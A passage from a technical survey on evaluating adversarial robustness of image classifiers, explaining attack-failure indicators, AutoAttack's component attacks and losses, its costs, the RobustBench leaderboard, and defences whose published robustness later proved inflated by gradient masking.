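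Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant weaknesses, but they do so to find weak spots in the defence, whereas the binarization test checks the attack. They give a small share of the training pictures wrong labels, train the defended network, and see whether a small change to each of these pictures makes the network return its original label. With 1% of the pictures relabelled and the kind of adversarial training Mądry and colleagues introduced, this worked for 91.10% of the pictures whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded 36.82% of the time. The gap is partly because Jung and Szyller chose pictures whose classification looked easy to change.

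### Reading the record of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, leave the defence as it is and inspect what happened during the search. They list six warning signs that software can check automatically, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | What sets it off | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the part of the defence that blocks it |
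| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points very close to the input | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless point | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
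| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model used for the search but not the defence | Search on the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Checking the signs in this order saves work. A tester checks the first two on about ten inputs, because an attack without usable gradients is not worth running on the rest. After the full attack, the tester uses the next three to find which inputs to attack again. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, the tester reruns it on a few inputs without the perturbation limit and looks for the sixth sign.

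Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven defences whose evaluations they considered flawed, with 100 test inputs for each. After the repairs, accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, and from 48% to 0% for an ensemble of networks whose designers had run only ten steps of PGD. It fell from 75% to 3% for a detector that four of the researchers had helped to design, and that nobody had previously shown to be vulnerable. As a control, they attacked an adversarially trained network. None of the indicators detected a problem, and the network's accuracy stayed at 48%.

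Some repairs were incomplete. For a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, the repaired attack cut accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators were still active, so a better attack could probably cut it further. Two self-tuning versions of PGD had left that defence's accuracy at 35% and 28%.

The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries had an unnoticed flaw, known as silent success, in which it returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had worked. Anyone who tested a defence with that code may have overrated it, even if they used the code correctly. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. They ran 102 attacks against nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one version of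 a self-tuning PGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. Settings such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss often explain such gaps, so a paper needs to report more than the attack's name.

A triggered indicator can be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also tested six respected defences, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the sixth indicator was triggered for every one. Even with no limit on the change to the picture, the attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten pictures tried. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The attacks certainly had a fault, but this does not show how far accuracy at 8/255 would fall if someone corrected it. Nor does an evaluation that triggers no indicators have to be sound, because the indicators, like software tests, find only known kinds of error.

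### What a completed checklist is worth

Carlini and colleagues say much the same about their own list, and in its first item they tell readers not to follow it mindlessly. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them. Some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy every item.

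In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described five signs of masked gradients, most of them failures of the sanity tests above, and warned that these might not cover every case. Designers of randomised defences then treated the absence of all five as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet pictures at a bound of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the noise.

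A tester following the full 2019 guidelines, which recommend averaging over a defence's randomness, would probably have caught this. But the guidelines leave a lot to the tester's skill, and the problem continued after they were published. The thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020 all came out after the guidelines, as did Sabre.

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate a defence poorly. They attributed this to the lack of a procedure that worked reliably without re-tuning the attacks for every new defence, rather than to carelessness. They also thought designers were badly placed to do that tuning well. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs with fixed settings, as the minimum test for any new defence.

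## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a set of test pictures and counts a picture as broken if any of them changes its label. Two are runs of Auto-PGD with different loss functions. Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its own step size. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the picture without using gradients. The tester supplies the model, the pictures and the limit on how much each picture may be changed, and Croce and Hein fixed all the other settings in advance.

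### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. Large steps carry the search across the permitted range but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak and may get stuck there. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such steps didn't give better results. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

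Each iteration has two lines:

u = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (u − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The top line is an ordinary PGD step with step size α. The bottom line moves the picture three quarters of the way to u and adds a quarter of the previous move. This added term is called *momentum*. Suppose a pixel value was 2 levels above its original at the last iteration and is 4 levels above it now, and the gradient points down. With a step of 4 levels, PGD would return the pixel to its original value. Auto-PGD lowers it by 3 levels and adds half a level of momentum, so it ends up 1.5 levels above the original.

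The first step is twice the bound (16 levels for a bound of 8), which is enough to move a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other.

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. For 100 iterations the intervals are therefore 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, and the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

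- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At iteration 22, for example, it must have risen on at least 17 of the 22 steps for the step size to survive.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches a search that keeps climbing and falling back without getting anywhere new.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps are useful only near a good point. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step shrinks from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

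The only remaining setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint would come at iteration 220, so the search would spend longer on large steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs made the loss rise more slowly at first but reach a higher final value.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 of the models, but the average gain was small. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single version of PGD. On most of the models where Auto-PGD lost, PGD did best with its largest step size, twice the perturbation bound. Croce and Hein think the gradients of those models are so unhelpful that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search.

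### How cross-entropy loss fails

A classifier computes a raw output for each class, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any predictions, so the model has the same adversarial examples as before. But the scaling can prevent an attack that uses the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, from finding any of them.

Cross-entropy turns the logits z into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct one:

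pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)   and   L = −log p_y

Its gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate logits:

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

If a picture has logits 10, 4 and 1, where 10 belongs to the correct class, the probabilities are 0.9974, 0.0025 and 0.0001, and the weights in the sum are −0.0026, 0.0025 and 0.0001. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the small size of these weights doesn't matter.

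When the logits are multiplied by 100, the second probability is about e^(−600), or 10^(−261). The 32-bit arithmetic that networks typically use cannot represent positive numbers much below 10^(−38), so the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1, 0 and 0. All three weights are then zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the picture.

The problem starts well before that. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculated that in standard software the correct class's weight in the gradient rounds to zero once its logit leads the others by about 16.6, and the remaining weights disappear at a lead of about 88. Tripling the logits in the example gives a lead of 18, so the attack would already be following a gradient without its most important term. Barron and colleagues rewrote the formula so that this term survives until the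 lead reaches 88, but this would not fix the version multiplied by 100. A designer can cause the problem by accident, because training tends to push the logits further apart even after the model has learned the right labels.

A CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues shows how much the scale of the logits can affect an attack. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran PGD with cross-entropy on it and measured 90.2% accuracy at a bound of 8/255. When they divided the logits by a million and reran the attack, accuracy fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

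### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

A tester could search for a good scaling factor for each model, but AutoAttack is meant to run without such tuning. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive number, cannot change the predicted label, so Croce and Hein wanted a loss that these operations don't change either.

An earlier loss from Carlini and Wagner meets half of this requirement. It is the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class, with a minus sign so that it rises as the lead shrinks:

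−( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ )

A constant added to every logit cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying the logits by 100 still multiplies the loss by 100, but dividing the loss by another difference between logits would cancel that factor too.

The gap between the largest and second-largest logits is no use as a divisor. When the model is right, that gap is the same number as the lead, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient zero. Croce and Hein used the gap between the largest and third-largest instead, which gives the *difference-of-logits-ratio* (DLR) loss:

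DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. For logits of 10, 4 and 1, the loss is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1) = −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −600/900, which is the same value. The gradient with respect to the pixels is also unchanged, so the search takes the same path.

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. If an attack changed the logits to 8, 7 and 1, the loss would rise to −0.14. If it changed them to 7, 9 and 1, with 7 still belonging to the correct class, the loss would be 0.25.

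The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. Carlini and Wagner's loss did almost as well as DLR, at 49.46%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with scaling without DLR by keeping cross-entropy and deriving a scaling factor that minimises the rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method gave stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy, DLR or Carlini and Wagner's loss.

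### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

An untargeted search usually pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another would be easier to reach. AutoAttack therefore runs the DLR version of Auto-PGD nine times per image, each time targeting a different one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it was not the target.

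The loss for a target class t needs a different divisor:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ( z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ )/2 )

With the previous divisor, the ratio would again be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the divisor prevents this. With logits of 10, 4, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the loss is −9/9.5, or about −0.95, and it can still increase.

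Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with an untargeted attack that had five random restarts. The targeted runs did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They reduced the accuracy of Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 model to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted attack. The untargeted attack was usually stronger on MNIST, but Square Attack was stronger still, so leaving the untargeted attack out weakened AutoAttack very little.

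### FAB

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a given bound. The *Fast Adaptive Boundary* attack (FAB) searches for the nearest one at any distance, and AutoAttack then checks whether that distance is within the bound.

FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current picture. Under an L-infinity bound, the estimated distance to the boundary between the correct class y and another class t is:

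distance = | z_t − z_y | / ( sum over all pixel values of the absolute slope of z_t − z_y )

The divisor is the fastest rate at which the gap can close if all the values change at once. If the gap is 6 and the slopes sum to 300, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or 5 levels. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 600/30,000, which is still 0.02, so bad scaling doesn't hinder FAB.

It then repeats these steps:

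1. Estimate where the flat boundary lies.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current picture, and the point on it nearest to the original picture.
3. Move to a weighted average of those two points, going slightly past the boundary. The second point gets a small weight (at most 10% in the CIFAR-10 experiments), which keeps the search from drifting too far from the original.
4. If the label has changed, save the result if it is the closest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back to the original picture and continue.

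In this way the search follows the boundary and gradually approaches the original picture. A final short search along the straight line between the original and the best result removes any unnecessary change. FAB has no step size that a tester could set badly. PGD with cross-entropy left the defence by Pang and colleagues with 90.2% accuracy, while Croce and Hein used FAB to reduce its accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling anything.

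The original FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes a great deal of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class per run, and it makes nine runs of 100 iterations for each image.

### Square Attack

All three attacks above depend on gradients. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, needs only the model's outputs. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full bound at random. Then it repeats a simple trial:

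1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, move all the values in the square to the top or the bottom of their permitted range, again at random.
3. Run the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead, and otherwise undo it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first ones cover about 80% of the picture, or about 29 pixels across in CIFAR-10. By the end of the 5,000 permitted queries, they are about 4 pixels across. The attack stops as soon as the label changes.

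Squares work well because many image networks begin with filters that each process a small square patch, and a square change covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an undefended ImageNet classifier, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random. On another classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

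A jagged loss surface traps PGD more easily than it traps a random search. Mosbach and colleagues needed 10,000 PGD starting points per picture to reduce a logit-squeezing network to 5.0% accuracy on MNIST. One run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced the same network to 2.6%. Randomness in the defence is a bigger obstacle to random search. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that combining several gradient-masking networks into a simple randomised ensemble easily defeats attacks of this kind.

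### What each attack catches

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks separately on each defence's full test set. Five of their CIFAR-10 results, at bounds of 8/255 or almost exactly that, show how differently the attacks can perform. Besides the models already mentioned, they include a defence by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and one by Chan and colleagues, which regularises the network's gradients during training. The figures are percentages of pictures still classified correctly:

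| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
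| Kim and Wang | 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |

On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is clearly weaker. A tester with only this kind of model would see little reason to run more than one attack.

The other rows show why AutoAttack includes the extra attacks. DLR and FAB both overcome the scaling problem in the defence by Pang and colleagues. The defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the network's output jump abruptly as the picture changes. FAB relies on a flat approximation of the decision boundary, which fails here, so it finds no adversarial examples. Square Attack doesn't use this approximation and does best. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy further, to 8.0% on 500 pictures. Square Attack also produced the lowest accuracy, or tied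 for the lowest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on all 49 models, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is still useful because it has an advantage on models that behave randomly.

### The worst case, input by input

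The last column of the table cannot be calculated from the four before it, because the attacks break partly different images. On Kim and Wang's model, FAB was the strongest single attack and left 35.41% accuracy, but the four together left 34.22%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the other three attacks broke 119 that FAB missed. Similarly, the three attacks besides targeted DLR broke 171 images that targeted DLR missed.

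AutoAttack counts a picture as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds, which matches the definition of robust accuracy. Averaging the four scores would give 47.32%, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked on each picture, so the average describes no attacker. Taking the lowest score would assume that the attacker had to choose one method for the whole test set. The combined figure's distance below the lowest score depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same pictures.

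AutoAttack computes the combined robust accuracy by running its attacks in order and passing on only the images that the model still classifies correctly. This saves time, but a standard run doesn't measure how well each attack would have done alone. To compare the gradient attacks with Square Attack, a tester needs the software's separate mode, which runs each attack on its own.

### The version for randomised defences

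A randomised defence can give different answers to the same picture, so an adversarial example that only just crosses the boundary may fail on the next run. FAB is badly suited to such defences because it returns points as close to the boundary as possible. On one randomised classifier, Croce and Hein measured 63.07% accuracy on FAB's adversarial examples and 11.69% on those from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD did better with cross-entropy than with DLR in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, though some tests used the same model at two different bounds. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so its examples are more likely to work even when the model's output varies.

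AutoAttack's "rand" version, meant for randomised models, runs untargeted Auto-PGD twice, once with each loss, and averages 20 gradient computations at every step. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack. The tester has to select this version, and the standard one can be misleading on such a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack uses a single run of the model to check whether an attack succeeded, so it can count a picture as a success when the model got it wrong by chance and would usually get it right.

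### Cost

The cost of an attack depends mainly on how often it runs the network forwards, to get an output, or backwards, to get a gradient. A picture that survives the whole standard version costs about 9,700 of these passes:

| Attack | Runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
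| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

FAB and Square Attack, which run last, use more than three quarters of the computation. Robust models take the most computation to test, because the earlier attacks leave more of their images for these two to try.

*Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attack adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, four defended models and one graphics processor. On a large network with strong adversarial training, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy caused errors on 28.6% of the images, and the targeted DLR runs raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, while the total time rose from about 9 minutes to 41. The pattern was almost the same on two other models without masked gradients. On the fourth model, which masks its gradients, Square Attack raised the error rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

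Melis, Scionis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack are not worth the computation they require on standard robust models. That is reasonable for a team checking many versions of a network it already understands. But nobody knows beforehand whether a new defence masks gradients, and AutoAttack includes these two attacks to check for that.

### Why the settings are fixed

If each team tunes its own attack, a gap between two defences' scores may reflect the tuning more than the defences. With fixed settings, both defences are tested with the same search, so a gap is easier to attribute to the models. The comparison is still imperfect, because the same search may come close to the worst case for one model and miss it badly for another.

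Changing the settings loses this benefit, even when each change seems sensible. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that left out FAB, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the test images to reduce computation. With 40 steps, Auto-PGD's first checkpoint comes at step 9 instead of step 22, which leaves the search much less time to explore. Every model took the same reduced test, so comparisons within the study are fair. But the scores could be higher than the standard version would give, and using only 2,500 images adds a sampling error of about plus or minus two points.

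The name "AutoAttack" does not fully identify the test. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions of DLR and FAB in August 2020, so earlier results come from a different set of attacks. Another version, AutoAttack+, takes more compute because it adds untargeted runs of DLR and FAB and gives the untargeted attacks five restarts. A usable report therefore states the version, the bound and the number of images. It can also give the random seed, since the attacks are partly random and use a new seed each time unless one is set.

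Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the *Less is More* researchers, argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack's fixed design has become a limitation. A tester with little computing power cannot run an approximation that needs less computation, and one with plenty cannot use it to get a tighter result. AutoAttack also tests a single bound and does not show how close it came to the worst case. Their alternative combines attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change, and it comes in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. They scored each method by how closely it matched the best results of a large pool of attacks across all bounds. Under L-infinity bounds, their largest set equalled or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models that they had not used to design the set.

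The differences were all less than one percentage point on that scale, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's results between the bounds at which they ran it, so this is only modest evidence that AutoAttack is weak at its usual bound. Their case against relying on one bound is stronger, because all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking when they varied the size of the L-infinity bound.

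## What AutoAttack has found and what it misses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from papers at recent leading conferences, and compared the results with the robust accuracy that the designers had published. They did not adjust the attacks to any of the defences. All but one model scored lower than published. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. The exception scored 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%. Its designers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes over seven times the computation that AutoAttack uses on an image that withstands all its attacks.

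Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so sampling error could explain differences of a few tenths of a point, but not the large ones. Among the 46 models in the study's main results, the median drop was 3.9 points, and most variants of ordinary adversarial training lost about that much or less.

The large drops changed the ranking. The three highest published accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255 were 68.7% (Zhang and Xu), 66.9% (Wang and Zhang) and 62.5% (Carmon and colleagues). Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 36.45% for Zhang and Xu's model and 26.93% for Wang and Zhang's, both well below the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained years earlier. Carmon and colleagues' model kept 59.53%, the best result in the group. Anyone choosing a defence by published accuracy would probably have started with one of the two weaker models.

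Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, using the version of AutoAttack designed for such defences. Every result was lower than the published one, seven by more than 10 points.

### Where each attack fails

Any one of the four attacks would have given a badly wrong answer somewhere, though for targeted DLR the errors were much smaller:

| Attack | Models (of 49) where it alone beat the published figure | Furthest it fell behind the best of the four | Defence on which this happened |
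|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points | Pang and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | 12 points | Xiao and colleagues |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points | Xiao and colleagues |
| Square Attack | 17 | 71 points | Chan and colleagues |

The table compares the attacks only with one another, so if all four failed on the same model, none would look worse than the others.

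### A comparison with a proof

Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network to be provably robust, and a verifier certified that it classifies at least 93.32% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under any attack within a bound of 0.3. Under AutoAttack, the network classified 93.96% correctly, so even a perfect attack could break at most 64 more pictures.

Square Attack caused nearly all of this drop and on its own reduced robust accuracy to 93.97%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 95.32% and FAB at 96.84%, so each missed more than a hundred images that another attack caused the model to misclassify. The small gap therefore supports the combination of attacks rather than gradient attacks in general.

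The RobustBench leaderboard lists a similar case on CIFAR-10, where a verifiable network has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack. But designers train such networks to be simple enough for a verifier to analyse, which probably also makes them easier to attack. AutoAttack is most likely to be wrong about defences that mask their gradients, and these rarely come with a certificate to check its result against.

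### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started RobustBench in 2020 to find out which of several thousand papers on adversarial robustness described real progress. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and offers more than 80 of the models for download, so others can attack them directly.

RobustBench's organisers argue that a standard test can measure robustness accurately for most models if their ranking restricts which models may enter. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation each time they classify a picture. These are the designs that most often defeat a fixed attack. Excluding them makes the scores more reliable, but the ranking's good record is therefore little evidence that the test would measure those designs accurately.

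AutoAttack also prints warnings when it detects signs of an unreliable result, such as Square Attack breaking pictures that the gradient attacks missed. RobustBench marks entries that trigger these warnings as potentially unreliable and invites outsiders to attack them. It lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that the organisers know of, and ranks entries by the latter.

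The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, a large 2024 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, scores 73.71% in both columns. It ranked first when the list was copied in April 2026, and in July Bunzel counted the same number of models, none published after 2024. Bunzel named a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone, and a stronger attack had already reduced it to 73.10%.

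A perfect score may not be possible at this bound. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top model, examined the 2,629 test pictures the model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified these pictures before and after the attack, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions. The study judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid and estimated human accuracy under attack at about 90% over the whole test set. This estimate is rough because there were only four judges, but it suggests that a change of 8 levels sometimes alters what people see, and that the top model's real shortfall is closer to 17 points than to 26.

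### Additions that looked like improvements

For 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, RobustBench lists no robust accuracy lower than AutoAttack's. For another eleven, the designers' own slower attacks lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.13 points. This is a good record, though for many of the 82 the reason may be that nobody has tried very hard to find a stronger attack.

Four entries lost more than two points. One was k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. In the other three, designers had taken a model that was already robust and added a component to it:

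| Component added | Original model, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to add 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but each model scored lower under the later attacks than it had without the component.

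When a value inside the network lies close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. This reduces the effect of the attacker's small changes, but it also removes the gradient for those values. The later attack still used Auto-PGD, with a usable approximation in place of the missing gradient. The neural ODE passes each picture's features through a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. Evaluators attacked it by building adversarial examples on the original model, and many of them also fooled the model with the ODE added.

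AutoAttack's warning appears beside the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All but not beside either MeanSparse entry. A missing warning is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, especially for a model with an unusual component.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which is outside the ranking, adds a component to the top-ranked model and reports 76.4% robust accuracy, compared with 74.1% for the original under the same reduced test. The component assigns each picture to the nearest of several class averages, which it partly recalculates from the other pictures in the batch. The paper acknowledges that this blocks gradients and that a naive evaluation would be misleading, so it builds adversarial examples on two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and adds Square Attack. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, but the 2.3-point lead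 is about as large as the apparent gains that disappeared in the table.

### Defences that the entry rules exclude

The errors are larger for defences that the rules would exclude. Some defences adapt at test time, adjusting the picture or the network during classification. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a range of these, including the neural ODE. None was significantly more robust than the fixed model it was built on, and some were less robust. They also needed more computation for each picture.

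Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Nie and colleagues (2022) reported about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack for DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced this to about 51% with ordinary PGD. They computed the gradient through the whole purification process and averaged it over many random draws, whereas the earlier test used an approximate gradient that took less computation. The original figure was about 20 points too high, but purification may still help, since 51% is far above zero.

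Researchers still rank purification methods by AutoAttack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists one at 73.05%, ahead of an adversarially trained network at 67.73%, and reports that its own method beats the second-best by an average of 0.36 points on CIFAR-10. An error close to the size of DiffPure's would make such a ranking meaningless.

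The defence in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had the steepest fall in accuracy. It gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. As further evidence of robustness, they showed that attacks on the model produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which attacks on ordinary networks rarely do. Within months, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 15% on both datasets in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradients, and they used standard techniques to bypass both.

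### The test as a target

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool for measuring robustness. When so many researchers use the same fixed test, they can end up designing defenses to pass it.

If a team builds twenty versions of a defence and keeps the one that scores highest under AutoAttack, its choice favours both robust versions and versions that AutoAttack happens to attack badly. An honest team could choose a version that masks its gradients without knowing it. The organisers of RobustBench give this risk as a reason for inviting attacks designed for particular defences.

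Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test, not "the ultimate adversarial attack". On that reading, the cases above don't refute their claim. A low score under AutoAttack shows that a defence isn't robust, but how much a high score means depends on the defence's design.

An AutoAttack result is quite informative for ordinary adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) introduces a faster form of this training and reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. FAB and Square Attack did not fool the model on any images where Auto-PGD had failed, which is consistent with the absence of gradient masking, according to the paper.

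Other critics object that AutoAttack is too strong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many ordinary image classifiers using FGSM and PGD instead, because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. A weaker attack separates these models' scores, but the resulting ranking may reflect how hard each model is to attack with a poor method. The paper also cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's results depend on image resolution and that its changes are easy to detect. But real attackers don't have to use AutoAttack, and an attacker who knows about a detector can search for changes that evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors in 2017.

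### Faster and automatically built successors

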